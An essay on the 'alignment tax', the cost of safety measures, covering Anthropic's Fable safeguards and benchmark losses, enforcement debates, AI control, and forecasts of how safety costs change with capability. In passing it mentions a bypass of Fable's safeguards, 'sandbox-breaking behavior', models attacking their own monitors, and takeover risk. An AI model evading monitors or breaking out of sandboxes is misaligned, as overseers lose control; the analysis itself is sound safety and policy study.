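Anthropic could reduce one tax by accepting more of another. It launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Customers in other fields got the model sooner. By August a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The update mainly helped people with health, educational and clinical questions, while requests for professional biology research and drug development still went to the weaker model.

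In independent tests collected in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the loss depended heavily on the subject. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable an overall score of 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when those questions counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting them as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. A tax that barely changes the average score can therefore still make the model almost useless to some customers.

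In September, Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, which allowed a cleaner measurement of the tax. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the more restricted Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. Even after a tax of about 5 points, Fable led Sol by more than 18 points, so the two companies were not on Leike's level playing field. Anthropic did not lead on every test. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long practical tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0% with its safeguards on, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

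Customers did object to the restrictions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the day after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was already backing down on hidden limits on using the model for AI research, which researchers and developers had called "secret sabotage". Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 partly as a response to customer feedback, and said its cybersecurity safeguards would interrupt users about 60% less often. Part of the reduction came from more accurate classifiers, and part from letting customers use the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

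The trend continued in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. The company thus accepted a high tax at first, contrary to the simplest version of Leike's argument, but then worked hard to lower it, as he would expect.

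Leike's argument leaves out that skimping on safeguards can also hurt a developer. Three days after the June launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone for almost three weeks. It then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

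Automated alignment research may not have to compete for customers, but inside a company it still competes with products for computing. OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20% of its computing for this research. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing.

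## What are the objections to judging safety methods by their cost?

The main critics were arguing with people other than Leike, and some wrote before he did. Most of their objections concern the tax framing in general. They still bear on his case, though some weaken it less than they first appear to.

### Enforcement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that every plan for safe advanced AI will sacrifice some capability. Testing a system for longer, making it wait for human approval and denying it internet access all make it safer but less useful. Byrnes therefore thought critics should ask how large a plan's tax is instead of rejecting the plan for having one, and that a lower tax was better as long as it was finite.

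Koen Holtman disagreed with that last step in a comment. People who want to prevent a race between developers need safety measures they can force selfish developers to use. They can punish a developer for skipping a measure only if they can detect that it did, so Holtman put ease of checking first and the developer's costs second.

A developer might use an expensive safety method but skip a cheaper one if inspectors are more likely to notice when the expensive one is missing. Suppose the fine for skipping a required method is $100 million, and the developer cares only about money. If inspectors catch 5% of developers who skip a $10 million method, the expected fine is $5 million, so the developer will skip it. If they catch 90% of those who skip a $50 million method, the expected fine is $90 million, so the developer will use it.

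Byrnes agreed that it helps if outsiders can check a measure, and added this to his post, but he still thought cost mattered. More people will pay a compulsory tax of 0.1% than one of 80%, because evading a small tax is less likely to be worth the lawyers, bad publicity and risk of prison. Cost would stop mattering only if enforcement were perfect, which he thought especially unlikely for AI research because people can do it in secret. In the example, halving a method's cost raises compliance as much as doubling the chance of detection.

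Holtman concluded that the two of them did not fundamentally disagree, but he disliked the word "tax". In British and American politics, he said, people who want to stop a government from doing something useful often call it a tax, while its supporters talk about enforcement. This is a good reason to choose another word when writing for politicians. The objection doesn't affect Leike's market argument, which already exempts standards enforced on every company.

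Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such a standard in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under the law he outlines, all frontier AI companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. This is a tax on time, but it differs from Leike's time-to-deployment tax because a company could sell the new model in the meantime. The wording also seems to let companies use the model for alignment research straight away.

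Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (Reuters, 2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both choices fit Leike's view that a company with close rivals can't delay for long on its own.

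Even the longer wait might not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. (The two estimates aren't independent, since both use modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.)

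Amodei had hoped for more than the 14-day commitment. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Häggström (2026) dismisses the commitment as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The proposal also depends on Holtman's test. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but normally not what its researchers use it for. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which he considers the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. He hasn't won much support for a law yet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

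### Whom the developer has to satisfy

A cheap method has an advantage only if developers choose methods by cost. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris examines when they do. He is criticising a model he often uses himself, rather than Leike's post. In this model, a developer spends a limited safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for their cost.

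The model works well for what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which agrees with the safety researcher about the risks but can't take its time, perhaps because a rival it considers dangerous is a year behind. A cheaper method lets it buy more safety with the same budget. The model can also work for a developer that cares much less about the risks, if safety-minded employees have some power over it. They might threaten to quit unless the company makes changes up to a certain total cost. The employees would then pick the changes they think prevent the most harm within that limit.

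Judging safety methods by their cost works badly when the developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or employees who haven't thought much about the risks. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Whether a measure gets adopted may also depend less on its cost than on how easy it is to explain, who happens to like it and whether anyone can verify it.

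Amodei gives an example of this kind of pressure from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. This is encouraging, but the pressure favours practices that job candidates have heard of. A technical change that prevented more harm at lower cost might not attract any recruits.

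In principle, a law could restore the link between cost and safety by capping the risk of an AI takeover at a fixed percentage per year. Companies would then look for the cheapest way to get below the cap. Shlegeris doesn't expect this. He thinks companies will impose a risk of something like 10% or 20% a year, and that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact limit.

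He still advises researchers to avoid extremely inconvenient or expensive methods. A few people inside AI companies may be able to prevent much harm with cheap techniques, although he now puts less weight on this and more on getting companies to accept larger costs. He also favours methods that outsiders can evaluate even if the company isn't very sincere about them. One example is AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is working against its developers.

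This seems a fair correction to Leike's argument. He explains why a company might reject a method with a high alignment tax, but a low tax won't get a method adopted if nobody with influence over the company asks for it.

### Work that may be unavoidably slow

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument is a more basic challenge, because it suggests that no adequate method will be quick. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it took ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

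He was answering people who accepted that a highly intelligent AI wouldn't automatically have good values, but doubted that alignment would take much extra time. His case relies heavily on comparisons with other kinds of engineering. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket comes from preventing an explosion. NASA has produced almost bug-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line. Space probes need extra testing because nobody can repair them after launch.

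Yudkowsky says these costs arise because engineers don't know in advance which part will fail, so they have to take extra care with everything. His example is the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, but it is a poor one because engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned about the seals before the 1986 Challenger disaster. His general point is still plausible for a new kind of system that nobody fully understands. A careful AI project would have to build tools for inspecting the system, have people approve its major actions and stop to investigate whenever something unexpected happened.

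The comparison with a space probe works well for an AI that could escape its developers' control, since they might not get a second attempt. It is weaker for current products, because developers can improve their safeguards after launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with crude biology safeguards and improved them two months later.

Yudkowsky's claim is about time, but several of the other comparisons are about money. Software that costs 100 times as much per line doesn't necessarily take 100 times as long, because a project can hire more people. He also chose fields in which safety is famously expensive. The 50% figure doesn't follow from any of his examples, so it is best read as an experienced guess that the delay will be substantial.

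If Yudkowsky is right, a company that rejects every slow method may reject every method that works. Leike could reply that he wants to shorten the delay by starting early and using AI to do the research, not by skipping necessary work. But AI would speed up the reckless project too. The careful project catches up only if AI helps more with alignment than with capabilities.

Lifland has a similar disagreement with Amodei. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If safety takes that long, lowering the alignment tax of individual methods won't be enough without an agreement.

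### A tax that changes as AI improves

Even an accurate measurement of today's tax could be a poor guide to the future. A commenter on Shlegeris's post worried that cheap control techniques might stop working as models get better at hacking, because a model could attack the software that monitors it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a general way to describe such changes in 2024. He wanted to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety, as a problem to solve once and as a continuing tax. In his scheme, C is the total investment in a technology's capabilities, and S is the total investment needed to keep it safe at that level of capability, measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is S divided by C, and the safety tax function gives this ratio at each level of capability.

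Suppose a technology needs a one-time $1 billion investment in safety research. The tax is 100% when developers have spent $1 billion on capabilities, 10% at $10 billion, and 1% at $100 billion. Fire-resistant building materials are roughly like this, because builders can keep using them in larger buildings. Computer security needs continuing work because new technology keeps creating new ways to attack computers. If every $10 billion of capability work required $1 billion of safety work, the tax would stay at 10%.

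Most technologies probably combine the two, with one large problem to solve and a smaller ongoing tax. The total tax then peaks before settling at a long-run level. A society that can easily sustain the long-run level may still fail at the peak. The size of the tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own curve.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe to be low for AI systems about as capable as people, because such systems would find it hard to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. He expects the tax to peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. By then, AI might have automated much of capabilities research but less of safety research, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. After that, he expects the tax to fall as researchers and their AI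 systems work out general methods.

Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident about any of this. His forecast of a fall relies partly on strong superintelligence having the philosophical judgement that good safety research may require. A commenter gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence would have such judgement unless its developers worked hard to provide it. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant a weaker competence, skill at complex questions with factual answers that can't be tested directly.

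The performance losses discussed earlier were measured on models that are probably well before any such peak. A two-point loss on a small language model is very weak evidence of how large the alignment tax would be for a superintelligence.

Leike avoids this mistake, since he expects current techniques to stop working and warns that a rising tax could make his repeated alignment work unaffordable. But a peak would weaken his exception even if the performance tax stayed the same. If the untaxed work in his example rose from 1% of a new model's development cost to 20%, the same 1,000% tax would raise the total from 11% to 220% of that cost.

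### Alignment that pays for itself

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that researchers should aim for a negative tax, meaning safety methods that also make AI more capable. Companies adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful, and it also made the models less toxic. AE Studio hoped to find techniques that did this on a much larger scale, so that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would have to use them. Such techniques would avoid Leike's adoption problem entirely. One of AE Studio's ideas was to build concern for others into an AI's own goals, on the theory that this would also make the AI better at cooperating with people.

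Several commenters thought the RLHF example was misleading because RLHF trains a model both to be helpful, which customers like, and to refuse harmful requests, which may still make it less useful. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues with two versions of Qwen3 8B supports this for English, where the version trained without safety examples usually gave the more helpful answer.

AE Studio's other main example was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times as well as its predecessor on one jailbreak test. AE Studio said o1 was both safer and more capable because OpenAI had rewarded each step of its reasoning instead of only the final answer. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't stated in its public documents whether it trained o1 this way.

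Other objections concerned what to count as a cost. Alignment research that improves a model still has a cost if the company could have improved the model more by spending the same money on ordinary capability research. More importantly, alignment research might make AI more useful on average, but the quickest route to a safe transformative AI might still be much longer than the quickest route to a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed that both could be true.

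The second distinction also matters for Leike's argument, because a negative tax on following instructions explains why companies adopted RLHF but doesn't show whether the same method can make a much more capable system safe. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* also considers whether a negative tax might be temporary.

### Does useful alignment speed up AI?

A method that makes AI more useful may also attract money and researchers to the field, which leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Christiano, who had led the early work on RLHF at OpenAI. RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible, and Patel thought ChatGPT must have brought billions of dollars into AI.

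Christiano accepted much of the criticism. He said that getting an AI to do what people want is part of making the technology work, so alignment also contributes to other harms. For instance, it could help an authoritarian ruler replace the many people whose cooperation a government now needs. He thought slower progress would be better on balance, and that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done a little harm.

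But Christiano didn't think researchers should stop working on alignment to slow AI down. That would gain time but raise the risk of takeover, and he thought limits on computing or on powerful models were a much better way to gain the same time. ChatGPT had also started policy discussions. Without it, a later model might have drawn the same surge of attention with less time left to respond. Developers would also make up some of any delay afterwards, and he guessed that slowing AI by a year at that point would lose half to two-thirds of its value this way.

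Overall, he believed that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of takeover before it speeds up AI by as much as a year. He gave no measurements to support this, and he was judging a field he helped to create.

He also argued that if the only harm from faster progress were less time for alignment, alignment work could never do more harm than good. This is too strong. If a method saves researchers three months of alignment work but brings dangerous AI a year closer, they end up with nine months less for alignment than they would have had without it. A method that customers love is more likely to have this effect than one they barely notice, so the method with the most negative tax isn't always the best.
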